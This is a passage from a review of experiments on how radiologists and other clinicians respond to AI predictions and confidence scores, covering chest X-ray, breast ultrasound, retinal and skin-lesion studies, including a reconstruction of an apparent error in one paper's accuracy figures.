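The median radiologist's recommendations implied that an unnecessary follow-up was about half as bad as a missed finding. A radiologist with those priorities would recommend follow-up when they put the probability of a finding above about 33%. In the example, the AI raises the radiologist's estimate from 30% to 38%, which would lead them to recommend follow-up even though three in four of these patients have no opacity.

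Underweighting the AI's evidence also limits the harm from treating it as independent. If the radiologist made the same mistake but gave the evidence full weight, their estimate would jump to 62%. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own, could make uncertain predictions more harmful.

Underweighting alone is guaranteed to do no harm only when *d* is exactly 1. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any other value can make some readings worse, but they consider their estimate of 0.88 close enough to 1. In the example, a radiologist with *d* = 0.88 who correctly allowed for the overlap would end up at 31%, slightly worse than without the AI. That error is much smaller than the one from double counting.

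When the AI showed a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, as only one of the two explanations predicts. A perfect reasoner would have lowered them, and so would one who only underweighted the AI. Radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI's prediction was close to zero. That conflicts with a simpler theory that they report whichever number is higher, their own or the AI's, perhaps because they fear being blamed for a missed finding.

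The model does less well on the size of the effects. Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by whether treating the AI as independent should help or harm:

| Predicted effect of seeing the AI | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from standard | Change in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Could go either way | 52.4% | +3.2 points | +0.1 points |
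| Harmful | 22.5% | +4.2 points | +2.3 points |

The signs agree in every row, but the observed effects are much larger. Regression to the mean may explain part of the difference, because the sorting depends on each radiologist's reading without AI.

The experiment is weaker evidence about literal warning flags than it first appears, because a radiologist who sees "40%" learns both that the AI is unsure and that the X-ray is more suspicious than average. The radiologists seem to have responded to the suggestion of disease. They might have handled a flag marked only "unreliable" better, since it would not suggest disease.

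### Objections to the result

The reference standard is the opinion of five experts, so a radiologist who disagreed with them may sometimes have been right. This matters most for ambiguous X-rays, on which the AI is also likely to be uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with several other standards. One used only the 73% of cases on which the experts' average was clearly above or below 50%, one counted a finding as present when that average was above 30%, and some used the consensus of the other participants. The pattern across AI predictions was qualitatively the same each time.

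The overall averages were less stable. Depending on the standard used to define the right answer, the AI's average effect ranged from moving readings 0.6 points closer to that answer to moving them 1.9 points further away. The AI's lead over the radiologists also depended on the standard. Against the participants' own consensus, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of them, although that standard may favour radiologists who read like their peers. The claim that the AI did not help on average therefore looks safer than the claim that it outperformed three-quarters of the radiologists.

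Difficulty alone cannot explain why radiologists read the uncertain cases less accurately when they saw the AI's prediction. The experiment assigned conditions at random and compared readings with and without AI on the same kinds of X-ray, so harder cases would have lowered accuracy in both. Difficulty could still explain why the harm was concentrated in the uncertain cases, since people may be more suggestible when an image is ambiguous. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the AI's displayed confidence, researchers would have to show different levels of confidence on the same X-ray, and this experiment used only the AI's real predictions.

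Radiologists may also use the slider differently, so that one person's 30% is another's 15%. Agarwal and colleagues rescaled the readings to match how often the findings were actually present, and the pattern across AI predictions remained. When they refitted the equation with rescaled readings for the radiologists' own opinions, the version with double counting again fitted best. But *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, so the two weights were nearly equal. The evidence that radiologists treated the AI as independent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave it too little weight.

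The choice of statistical method seems to matter less. In an earlier version of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) calculated the right combined probabilities with another machine-learning technique and also found both mistakes. Paying some radiologists a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effect on accuracy.

The AI model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and reduces each X-ray to 320 × 320 pixels, which no reanalysis can change. A current model would probably make fewer errors and give fewer mid-range probabilities, so this kind of harm might be rarer. But it would still use the same image as the radiologist, who would still be tempted to count the same evidence twice. Yu and colleagues also point out that the display did not mark where on the image a finding was, which could have helped radiologists check a doubtful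 prediction.

If the estimates are right, radiologists should rarely see the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which airspace-opacity cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with AI. When missing a finding is very harmful, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI, which amounts to withholding many of its uncertain predictions. Gao, Pang and colleagues have since used data from radiologists working with AI to test a method for making such choices case by case (*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, 2026). Agarwal and colleagues' calculation, like the Dutch simulation, assumes that radiologists would read the same way under the new arrangement.

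### When the AI was confident and wrong

Yu and colleagues looked at how the AI's effect on readings varied with the size of its error, using 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. They measured error as the AI's distance from the five experts' average probability. When the AI was within 20 points of the experts, seeing its prediction brought readings 0.7 points closer to the experts' average. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing its prediction moved readings 16.8 points further away.

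An error of more than 80 points is possible only when the AI's prediction is below 20% or above 80%, so these were all confident errors. They did more harm per reading than any other group, but there were only 371 such readings, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group.

All of these errors were overestimates, in which the AI gave a high probability to a finding that the experts considered very unlikely. The experiment therefore shows that a confident false alarm can mislead radiologists, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the AI confidently gives a low probability to a disease that is present. The closest evidence is from predictions that were 60 to 80 points too low. Readings of those cases were 3.6 points worse with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.5 points worse to 2.4 points better. Yu and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate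 the effect of an AI error from that of the X-ray on which it occurred.

### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI on the two main findings. In the analysis by Yu and colleagues, years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict who benefited. Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict it either. A naive analysis suggested that weaker radiologists gained more, but the link disappeared when the researchers measured skill and improvement on separate cases to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

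*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analyzed Collab-CXR, the public version of the data, and found that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated gained more from the AI. Martin measured calibration by comparing each radiologist's average confidence without AI with how often that radiologist was right. Giving a finding a 20% probability, for example, counts as 80% confidence that it is absent. Each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an additional gain of 0.493 percentage points in accuracy. This is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points, from 90.09% to 90.61% across 15 findings.

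The evidence linking calibration to improvement is fragile, although the link is plausible because people who know how reliable they are should be better at deciding when to defer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.93, and calibration had no relationship with improvement (−0.009 points) unless Martin also accounted for accuracy. With a standard alternative measure of calibration, the estimate fell to 0.363 and was no longer statistically significant. In Design 2, where the same radiologists read the same X-rays weeks apart, the estimate was 0.153, also not significant. Martin did not preregister the analysis.

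His measure also averages over all of a radiologist's readings. Like an AI, a radiologist can be well calibrated without being less confident in the readings they get wrong. It is therefore unclear whether well-calibrated radiologists gained more because they were better at discounting the AI's uncertain predictions.

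## 28 breast-care clinicians shown high and low confidence scores

A chest X-ray prediction of 40% meant both that the AI was unsure and that disease was more likely than usual. An experiment with breast ultrasound comes closer to testing confidence alone. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians saw an AI's diagnosis with a percentage for each possible answer, so the same diagnosis could come with a high or a low score. When the score was low, clinicians trusted the AI less and took longer, but there is no sign that they were more accurate. The paper also reports that high scores made clinicians less accurate, but the figures behind that claim almost certainly contain an error.

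### Five stages in a fixed order

All the clinicians worked in the United States. Seventeen were radiologists, five were oncologists and six had other roles in breast care, such as surgery. They had nine years of experience on average, and about 65% had already used AI to help diagnose breast cancer. They took part online, without supervision, for $80 each. For every image, the possible answers were healthy, benign tumour and malignant tumour.

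The team had described the AI in an earlier paper (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, *An Architecture to Support Graduated Levels of Trust for Cancer Diagnosis*, 2024). One neural network outlines the suspicious area and another classifies the image. The researchers trained it on a public set of 780 ultrasound images, and it reached 81% accuracy. Every clinician went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each:

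| Stage | What the clinician saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | The image alone |
| 2 | The image and the AI's diagnosis |
| 3 | The same, plus a percentage for each of the three answers |
| 4 | The same, plus the estimated location of any tumour |
| 5 | The same, with high- and low-confidence areas marked within that location |

No stage included a warning that a diagnosis might be unreliable. For their analysis, Rezaeian and colleagues took the highest of the three percentages on each image from stages 3 to 5 and called it "high confidence" if it was at least 90% and "low confidence" otherwise. They give no reason for choosing 90%. Scores of 89% and 45% both count as low, and clinicians did not see the cutoff. Low-score images are the nearest equivalent to flagged cases, but some of them may not have looked doubtful to clinicians.

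From stage 2 onwards, clinicians used five-step scales to rate how much they agreed with each AI diagnosis and how much they trusted it. If their agreement was below neutral, a box opened for them to enter their own diagnosis. The researchers compared low-score and high-score images with those in stage 2, where clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis without a score. In principle, this separates the effect of the score from the effect of the diagnosis.

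### Less trust and more time on low scores

| Outcome | Stage 2, no score | Change with low scores | Change with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.031 | −0.163 (*p* = 0.023) | +0.103 (*p* = 0.169) |
| Agreement | 3.224 | −0.186 (*p* = 0.005) | +0.108 (*p* = 0.121) |
| Time per image | 0.260 | +0.131 (*p* = 0.009) | −0.012 (*p* = 0.818) |
| Accuracy, as printed | 0.738 | −0.087 (*p* = 0.675) | −0.015 (*p* = 0.020) |

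Each change is a coefficient (β) from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinicians. The coefficient is the average difference from stage 2, in the outcome's own units. For trust, −0.163 means ratings were about a sixth of a step lower on average, equivalent to a one-step drop on one image in six. Accuracy is a proportion, so 0.738 means 73.8% of answers were right, and a change of 0.01 is one percentage point.

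The researchers do not give a unit for time. Minutes are the most plausible, which would mean clinicians spent about 16 seconds per image in stage 2 and about 8 seconds more when the score was low. That is an increase of about 50%, though the researchers call it small.

High scores did not significantly change trust, agreement or time. Rezaeian and colleagues write in their abstract that high scores "substantially increased trust", but the increase was a tenth of a step, and their results section describes it as not significant. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2026) repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title. The claim also fits poorly with another of the team's papers on 28 clinicians. *Clinician perspectives on trust and adoption of AI in breast cancer diagnosis* (Rezaeian, Ghorbanichemazkati and colleagues, 2026) found that adding explanation features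 did not significantly improve trust or performance.

The 2025 paper also has weak evidence for its conclusion that confidence scores raised stress. Stress was 0.214 of a step higher in stage 3, when the scores first appeared, but the increase was not significant (*p* = 0.185). The only significant increase came in stage 4, when clinicians also saw the tumour's location.

### An error in the accuracy figures

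The accuracy results are hard to believe as printed. The 1.5-point fall with high confidence scores is statistically significant, but the 8.7-point fall with low scores is far from significant. That could happen only if the first estimate were far more precise than the second.

The standard error of each estimate can be calculated from the size of the effect and its *p*-value. For high scores, a *p*-value of 0.020 means that the effect is 2.33 times its standard error, which would therefore be 0.6 points. For low scores, a *p*-value of 0.675 means that the effect is 0.42 times its standard error, which would be 20.7 points. For the other three outcomes, the two standard errors are nearly equal, as they should be when the same clinicians rated both groups of images.

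Two numbers were probably swapped. Switching either the two effects or the two *p*-values back brings both standard errors to about 3.6 or 3.7 points, but the conclusion depends on which pair was swapped. If the effects were swapped, clinicians did much worse with high scores. If the *p*-values were swapped, they did much worse with low scores, and high scores made no clear difference.

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), a companion paper, helps to decide between them. It reports results by stage instead of by score. The two papers appear to use the same data, since their participants and their stage 2 figures for trust, agreement and time match. A Stevens Institute of Technology press release, *Studies Investigate How AI Can Aid Clinicians in Analyzing Medical Images* (2025), also describes a single study of 28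 clinicians reported in two papers.

The average change across stages 3 to 5 should be close to a weighted average of the low-score and high-score changes. For trust, agreement and time, the two papers' results are consistent if about 56% of the images had low scores. The last column below applies the same weights to accuracy. The companion paper's actual average change in accuracy is −4.5 points.

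| Version of the accuracy result | Low scores (standard error) | High scores (standard error) | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | −8.7 (20.7) | −1.5 (0.6) | −5.5 |
| Effects swapped | −1.5 (3.6) | −8.7 (3.7) | −4.7 |
| *p*-values swapped | −8.7 (3.7) | −1.5 (3.6) | −5.5 |

Swapping the effects fits best, and the standard errors also support it. For trust and agreement, they are about 5% larger for high scores than for low ones. Swapping the effects reproduces this pattern, while swapping the *p*-values reverses it. This reconstruction relies on rounded figures. The journal abstract repeats that high scores reduced accuracy but gives no coefficients that would confirm or correct the reconstruction.

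If the reconstruction is right, the fall in accuracy with high confidence scores was nearly six times the 1.5 points given in the text. The estimate would also be much less certain than a standard error of 0.6 points implies, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points.

### Whether high scores caused overreliance

Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the fall to overreliance, meaning clinicians accepted confident diagnoses without checking them properly. Onur Asan, one of the researchers, warns in the press release that some clinicians may develop "a blind trust" in AI. The experiment provides little evidence that this happened.

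The stage-by-stage results in the companion paper are the main reason for doubt. In stage 3, where the confidence scores were the only new information, accuracy was 0.5 points higher than in stage 2 (*p* = 0.835). Accuracy fell only when tumour locations were added in stage 4, to 7.3 points below stage 2. It was 6.8 points below in stage 5, and both differences were significant. High scores could still have done harm in stage 3 if clinicians improved by a similar amount on the low-score images, but the researchers do not break down each stage by score.

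The tumour locations may not explain the 7-point loss either. Because the order was fixed, clinicians reached stage 4 after 30 images and may have been tired. The later images may also have been harder, as the researchers do not report matching the sets for difficulty. With only ten images per stage, a loss of 7 points is less than one extra mistake per clinician. If all 28 saw the same images, a single misleading scan could account for most of the loss. The statistical model does not allow for differences between images, so its *p*-values are probably too small.

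It is also unclear why relying on this AI would lower accuracy. Following an AI more often makes a clinician less accurate only if the AI is wrong more often than the clinician would have been. This AI was right 81% of the time in development, and the clinicians were right 73.8% of the time in stage 2. If the AI did as well on the images in the experiment, a clinician who accepted every diagnosis would have scored above that average. For overreliance to explain the fall, the AI must have done unusually badly on the images where it was most confident. It may have, but the researchers do not report how often it was right on the images they showed. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, gave confident predictions too little weight.

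Rezaeian and colleagues' method of scoring accuracy makes the question harder to settle. They counted the AI's diagnosis as the clinician's own if the clinician's agreement with it was above neutral. They do not explain how they scored neutral ratings, and there may have been many, since average agreement was only 3.2 on a scale where 3 was neutral. Clinicians also gave no diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so nobody can tell when a high confidence score led them to abandon a right answer.

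### Whether low scores caused the caution

The results for low scores are more convincing because trust, agreement and time all changed in the expected direction. The companion paper adds some support, as clinicians rated the AI's accuracy about a third of a step lower after stage 3 than after stage 2 (*p* = 0.011). Seeing the percentages may therefore have made them more sceptical in general. The evidence is still modest, because only the fall in agreement would pass a strict correction for the eight comparisons in the main analysis, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.006. The increase in time narrowly fails.

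The caution may also have come from difficult images rather than from low scores. A tumour's blurred edge could both lower the AI's confidence score and make a clinician hesitate, even if the score was not shown. Another team's experiment with 220 physicians avoided this problem by assigning confidence levels at random.

The display could also have had an effect. Stage 5, which had the most complicated display, was the only stage in which agreement was significantly lower and time significantly longer than in stage 2. If many of the low-score images were in that stage, clinicians may have been reacting to the extra markings. The researchers do not report how the scores were spread across the stages.

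Clinicians may have spent some of the extra time filling in the box that opened when they disagreed, but this probably explains only a small part of it. If low scores led to disagreement on one more image in ten, each box would have to take about 80 seconds to add 8 seconds to the average.

The experiment does not show that the extra time clinicians spent improved their diagnoses. The most likely reading of the accuracy figures is that they did 1.5 points worse on low-score images than in stage 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 points worse to 5.5 points better, so a useful gain is still possible. If the low-score images were harder, extra care might have kept accuracy from falling further.

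The results do not separate the AI's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones, so they do not give the correction rate. A low score could have led clinicians to catch cancers the AI had missed or to doubt its correct diagnoses, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy figure.

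## 220 physicians shown randomly assigned confidence levels

A clinician who hesitates over a low confidence score may be reacting to the score or to a difficult image. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment that can separate these effects because the scores were assigned at random. In 2022, Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood of Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues had 220 physicians diagnose chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The physicians corrected only a quarter of the AI's errors, and the confidence scores seem to have had little effect on them. But no score was lower than 65%, so the experiment was a weak test of how physicians would respond to a real warning.

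### Separating the score from the image

The AI in Verboom's mammography study was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, according to RSNA. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, so a radiologist would probably spend longer on these mammograms even without seeing a score.

It is hard to say what made clinicians slower on the low-score breast ultrasounds that Rezaeian and colleagues showed them, because images with low scores may take longer to read anyway. Suppose readers spend 50 seconds on a hard image and 30 seconds on an easy one, and half the images are hard. An AI gives low scores to 70% of the hard images and 20% of the easy ones, but the readers never see the scores. They will still average 45.6 seconds on low-score images and 35.5 seconds on high-score images. A researcher who compared the two groups could mistake this 10-second difference for an effect of the scores.

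Because the scores are randomly assigned, one physician may see a confidence score of 68% on an X-ray while another sees 91% on the same X-ray. Hard X-rays get high scores as often as easy ones do, so difficulty can't explain a consistent difference in how physicians respond to high and low scores. That difference must come from the score or from something the researchers changed along with it.

### Eight X-rays and a simulated AI

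All 220 physicians worked in the United States. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 practised internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents, doctors still training in their specialty. They took part online for a $10 gift card. Prinster's team excluded another 54 people who failed attention checks.

Each physician diagnosed eight X-rays. The AI's advice was correct on six and wrong on two, which the researchers picked at random. Every suggestion came with a confidence score, a random whole number from 65% to 94%. The physicians saw no warnings, so the nearest equivalent to a flagged case is one with a score in the lower half of that range, from 65% to 79%.

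The physicians read a short clinical history and opened the X-ray. When they were ready, they saw the advice, the score and one of two kinds of explanation. Some physicians always got boxes around the relevant areas of the X-ray, while the others always got a typical X-ray of the AI's suggested diagnosis for comparison. The physicians could accept, edit or discard the advice. They then gave a diagnosis, said how confident they were in it and rated how useful the advice had been.

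The researchers told the physicians that the AI performed about as well as experts.

### A correction rate of 25%

When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% of the time with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Across both groups, physicians corrected 107 of 429 errors.

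| Right diagnosis | AI's wrong suggestion | Physicians right after correct advice | Physicians right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pneumonia | 92% | 30% |
| Dislocated collarbone | Thickened lung lining | 97% | 23% |
| Hiatus hernia | Normal | 88% | 21% |
| Collapsed right lung | Pneumonia | 97% | 26% |
| Pneumonia | Congested lung veins | 95% | 53% |
| Broken rib | Lung nodule | 54% | 14% |
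| Fluid in the lungs | Pneumonia | 94% | 19% |
| Collapsed left lung | Pneumonia | 93% | 19% |
| All | | 89% | 25% |

No physician read the X-rays without AI advice, so the low correction rate could partly reflect hard cases. Results for the normal X-ray suggest that deference to the AI was also a major reason. When the AI suggested pneumonia, 70% of physicians misread this X-ray, compared with 8% when the AI correctly suggested it was normal. It is unlikely that so many would have found disease in a normal X-ray without being prompted.

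The X-rays and the design of six correct and two wrong suggestions came from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment without confidence scores. There, radiologists were about 40 points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and other physicians about 38 points. In Prinster's experiment, the gap was 64 points. The scores and explanations may have made physicians defer more to the AI, but the comparison is only suggestive because the experiments recruited different people and presented the advice differently.

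Gaube and colleagues also found that physicians felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. They proposed that an AI that communicated its confidence could prevent overreliance when physicians already had doubts. Prinster's team tested part of that idea by adding confidence scores, but the scores were randomly assigned, so physicians could not use them to tell when the AI was wrong.

### What the scores changed

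Physicians were about equally confident in their own diagnoses whether the AI's confidence score was high or low (β = −0.004, *p* = 0.82). The scores also had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice (estimated difference of 0.16 points on a scale from −4 to 4, *p* = 0.22).

Physicians rated correct advice as more useful than wrong advice, by 1.23 points among radiologists and 0.39 points among the other physicians. Because the confidence scores were random, the physicians must have noticed something in the X-rays or the advice itself. Yet even those who doubted wrong advice often seem to have followed it.

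The scores did appear to affect accuracy, depending on the type of explanation and the physician's specialty. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists more than comparison images did, but the difference was clear only when the score was low. For the other physicians, boxes were clearly better only when the score was high.

The table shows this advantage as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means both explanations worked equally well, and a higher ratio means boxes worked better. An increase in accuracy from 85.3% to 92.8% corresponds to a ratio of 2.2.

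| Advantage of boxes when advice was correct | Scores of 65–79% | Scores of 80–94% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3.1 (*p* = 0.03) | 1.8 (*p* = 0.28) |
| Other physicians | 1.1 (*p* = 0.84) | 5.1 (*p* = 0.002) |

Prinster's team suggest that boxes shown with high confidence were especially persuasive to non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of comparison images with low scores. If they are right about the radiologists, a low score can make an expert doubt correct advice unless the AI also shows where to look. Doubt caused by flagging a correct output lowers *k* in the accuracy formula.

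However, the researchers also changed the explanations to match the scores. With high scores, the boxes fitted the abnormality more tightly and the comparison images were more typical of the disease. This makes the simulation more realistic, but random assignment then separates the score only from the difficulty of the X-ray, not from the quality of the explanation. Non-radiologists may have done better with high-score boxes simply because they were more precise.

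The pattern among radiologists could also easily be due to chance. The advantage was statistically significant at low scores but not at high scores, which does not show that its size differed between them. The difference, calculated from the published *p*-values, is about as large as its standard error. The evidence for the other physicians is stronger.

A second experiment with the same patient cases helps to show how boxes affect accuracy when there is no score. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice, with or without marks on the image. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among non-radiologists (*p* = 0.042) and 3.4 points among radiologists (*p* = 0.12). So non-radiologists can benefit from boxes without a high score beside them. In Prinster's experiment,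 either the low scores cancelled that benefit or the looser boxes did not provide it.

### Whether low scores helped physicians catch errors

Prinster's team report accuracy by confidence score only for correct advice, so they don't show how often physicians corrected wrong advice at low and high scores separately. Their statistical models allowed the effect of the score to depend on whether the advice was right, so a large effect on the correction rate would probably have appeared among their main results.

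The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Because half of the possible scores were low, about 215 wrong suggestions had low scores and about 215 had high ones. With a correction rate near 25%, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points between the two groups. If low scores had raised the correction rate from 22% to 28%, the experiment would probably have missed it, although correcting six more errors in every hundred could matter a great deal to patients.

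The article's results on time cover the type of explanation and the correctness of the advice, but not the confidence scores. Physicians spent about 17% less time on advice that came with boxes than on advice that came with comparison images. They spent about the same time on wrong advice as on correct advice. With comparison images, they spent 23.5 seconds on wrong advice and 22.7 seconds on correct advice. With boxes, they spent 19.6 and 19.0 seconds.

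Boxes also made physicians quicker to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. An AI that draws a box around a suspicious area but reports a moderately low confidence score may therefore give conflicting signals, and physicians in this experiment seem to have responded more to the box.

### Why a real flag might work differently

A score of 65% still sounds like a recommendation, because it implies that the AI is right about two times in three. Under the 90% cutoff in the breast-ultrasound experiment, 25 of the 30 possible scores in this study would have counted as low. Physicians might respond quite differently to a score of 40% or to an explicit warning, particularly if nobody had just told them that the AI was as good as an expert.

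The scores were also uninformative, because errors received high scores as often as correct suggestions did. They averaged about 80% and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they were not far from calibrated overall, but the physicians would have done best to ignore them. The physicians could not have known this in advance, and eight X-rays gave them little opportunity to find out. In a hospital, they could learn over months whether low scores tend to accompany errors, and adjust how much they rely on the scores.

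In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger response to confidence labels among 184 members of the public, who solved 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI. Each of the AI's suggestions was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the label was helpful (high on a correct suggestion or low on a wrong one), but by only 2 points when it was misleading. Every participant saw the same label on the same puzzle, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of this result. People who find a puzzle very hard also have more reason to depend on a label than a radiologist reading an X-ray does.

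Better calibration alone may not help. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that calibrated uncertainty did not significantly improve laypeople's reliance compared with a model's uncalibrated confidence.

The large share of residents is another reason for caution. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents chose how to manage simulated breast cases after seeing an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Their accuracy was 84.0% when the estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it contradicted it. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%, so nearly all of the drop was among less experienced residents. The AI estimated cancer risk, not its own confidence, but the results suggest that specialists with many years of practice might be harder to mislead than most of Prinster's participants.

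### Later studies with informative scores

Nobody appears to have repeated Prinster's experiment with scores from a working AI. Real scores can't be assigned to cases at random and still be informative, so their effect is hard to separate from that of case difficulty. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a link between a language model's confidence and how effectively readers used its advice on chest images, but easier images could also produce that link. Randomising which physicians see the real scores, then comparing those who do with those who don't on the same cases, would solve this.

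Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, using written cases instead of images. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers calculated by averaging ratings from three language models. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

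This is better evidence that an informative warning can help than Prinster's experiment provides. However, the group that saw the traffic lights also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, which may explain part of the improvement. The overall score also combines cases with and without planted errors, so it does not show how many errors the warnings helped physicians catch or what happened when a light was wrongly green.

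*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) did include errors to which a model had given low uncertainty. Five medical experts saw an AI's blood cell classifications with uncertainty scores, then explanations of where the uncertainty came from. The explanations increased their confidence in correct, low-uncertainty outputs and reduced it in wrong, high-uncertainty ones. The study reports no such improvement for wrong, low-uncertainty outputs, but five experts and nine questions were hardly enough to settle whether explanations help in those cases.

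## Eye, skin and bowel specialists shown the AI's certainty

Working AI models give more informative signals of certainty than the random scores in Prinster's experiment, and ophthalmologists, dermatologists and endoscopists have all diagnosed images while seeing such signals. Most of these experiments found that the AI improved accuracy. Where researchers measured how sure the AI looked, clinicians followed it more often when it looked surer. This can mislead them when the AI looks confident but is wrong, and in the main colonoscopy experiment about two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers looked confident to the endoscopists.

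### Retinal photographs with a bar for each grade

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale, from none to proliferative, the most severe form. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs unaided, with a model's predictions, or with the predictions and a heatmap of the regions that most influenced them.

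The ophthalmologists saw each prediction as a histogram of the possible grades. A single tall bar indicated high certainty, and several shorter bars indicated uncertainty. They saw no warnings, so a photograph whose prediction was spread over several bars is the nearest equivalent to a flagged case. The histogram is less ambiguous than the single probability in the chest X-ray experiment because it shows which grades remain possible.

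With the histogram, sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy rose from 79.4% to 87.5%, while specificity fell from 96.6% to 96.1%. In a clinic where one patient in ten had moderate or worse disease, this would mean finding about eight more of them per 1,000 patients screened, with four or five more false alarms. Readers became more confident and took longer, though they sped up as the experiment went on. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy for patients with retinopathy but lowered it for patients without.

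Another abstract of the study, by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), covers nine readers and gives one result by model certainty. When a patient had some retinopathy and the model's certainty was low, showing heatmaps with the histogram helped more than showing the histogram alone. That makes sense, since a reader who sees that the model is unsure still needs to know where to look. Because both conditions included the histogram, the comparison does not show what the histogram itself contributed.

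*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes a case in which seeing the model's scores may have helped ophthalmologists a good deal. An expert panel had graded a photograph as moderate retinopathy. The model's highest score was for "no retinopathy", but it also gave some weight to "moderate". Two of the three ophthalmologists who read the photograph alone saw no disease, while all three who saw the model's scores gave the right grade. Seeing only the model's top answer might have reinforced the error.

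It is only one image, chosen as an illustration. To test the idea properly, the researchers would have needed a fourth condition in which readers saw the model's top grade without the other bars.

### A retinal AI with a confidence percentage

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent retinal experiment. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, decided whether photographs showed any retinopathy. Each round had 60 photographs, which the researchers chose so that the AI was wrong on 15. In the second round, the ophthalmologists saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0% to 100%. In the third, they also saw boxes around suspicious regions.

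| | Alone | AI's answer and confidence | The same, plus boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Seeing the AI's answer and confidence made readers about as accurate as the AI (75%) but did not save time. Readers were faster only with the boxes, and practice may explain part of that, because the paper does not mention varying the order of the rounds. Readers' own confidence did not change significantly.

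Djoumessi and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the AI's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions. With six readers and 15 wrong AI answers, each round had 90 readings, enough to detect a change of roughly 20 percentage points but not one of 10. They also do not separate the results by the confidence shown, so readers who ignored the percentages would look the same as readers who used them well.

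In a side check, two clinicians examined 30 photographs that the AI had called diseased with more than 75% confidence, although the reference label was "healthy". The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark early retinopathy, but these were too few or too slight for a diagnosis. Such errors are hard to reject because a doctor who looks closely will find something that seems to confirm the AI's answer.

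Some developers design their AI to withhold doubtful answers instead. The AI in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD activity* (2026) assesses scans for active macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. It makes no recommendation when its activity score falls between 33 and 64, and its recommendations on the remaining scans were 92.3% accurate. Like the Dutch mammography simulation, this study did not test how doctors respond to the AI.

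### Seven probabilities for a skin lesion

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested several ways of showing a model's output. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and just over half were board-certified dermatologists. Each participant chose among seven diagnoses for a pigmented lesion, then saw the model's output in one of these ways and answered again.

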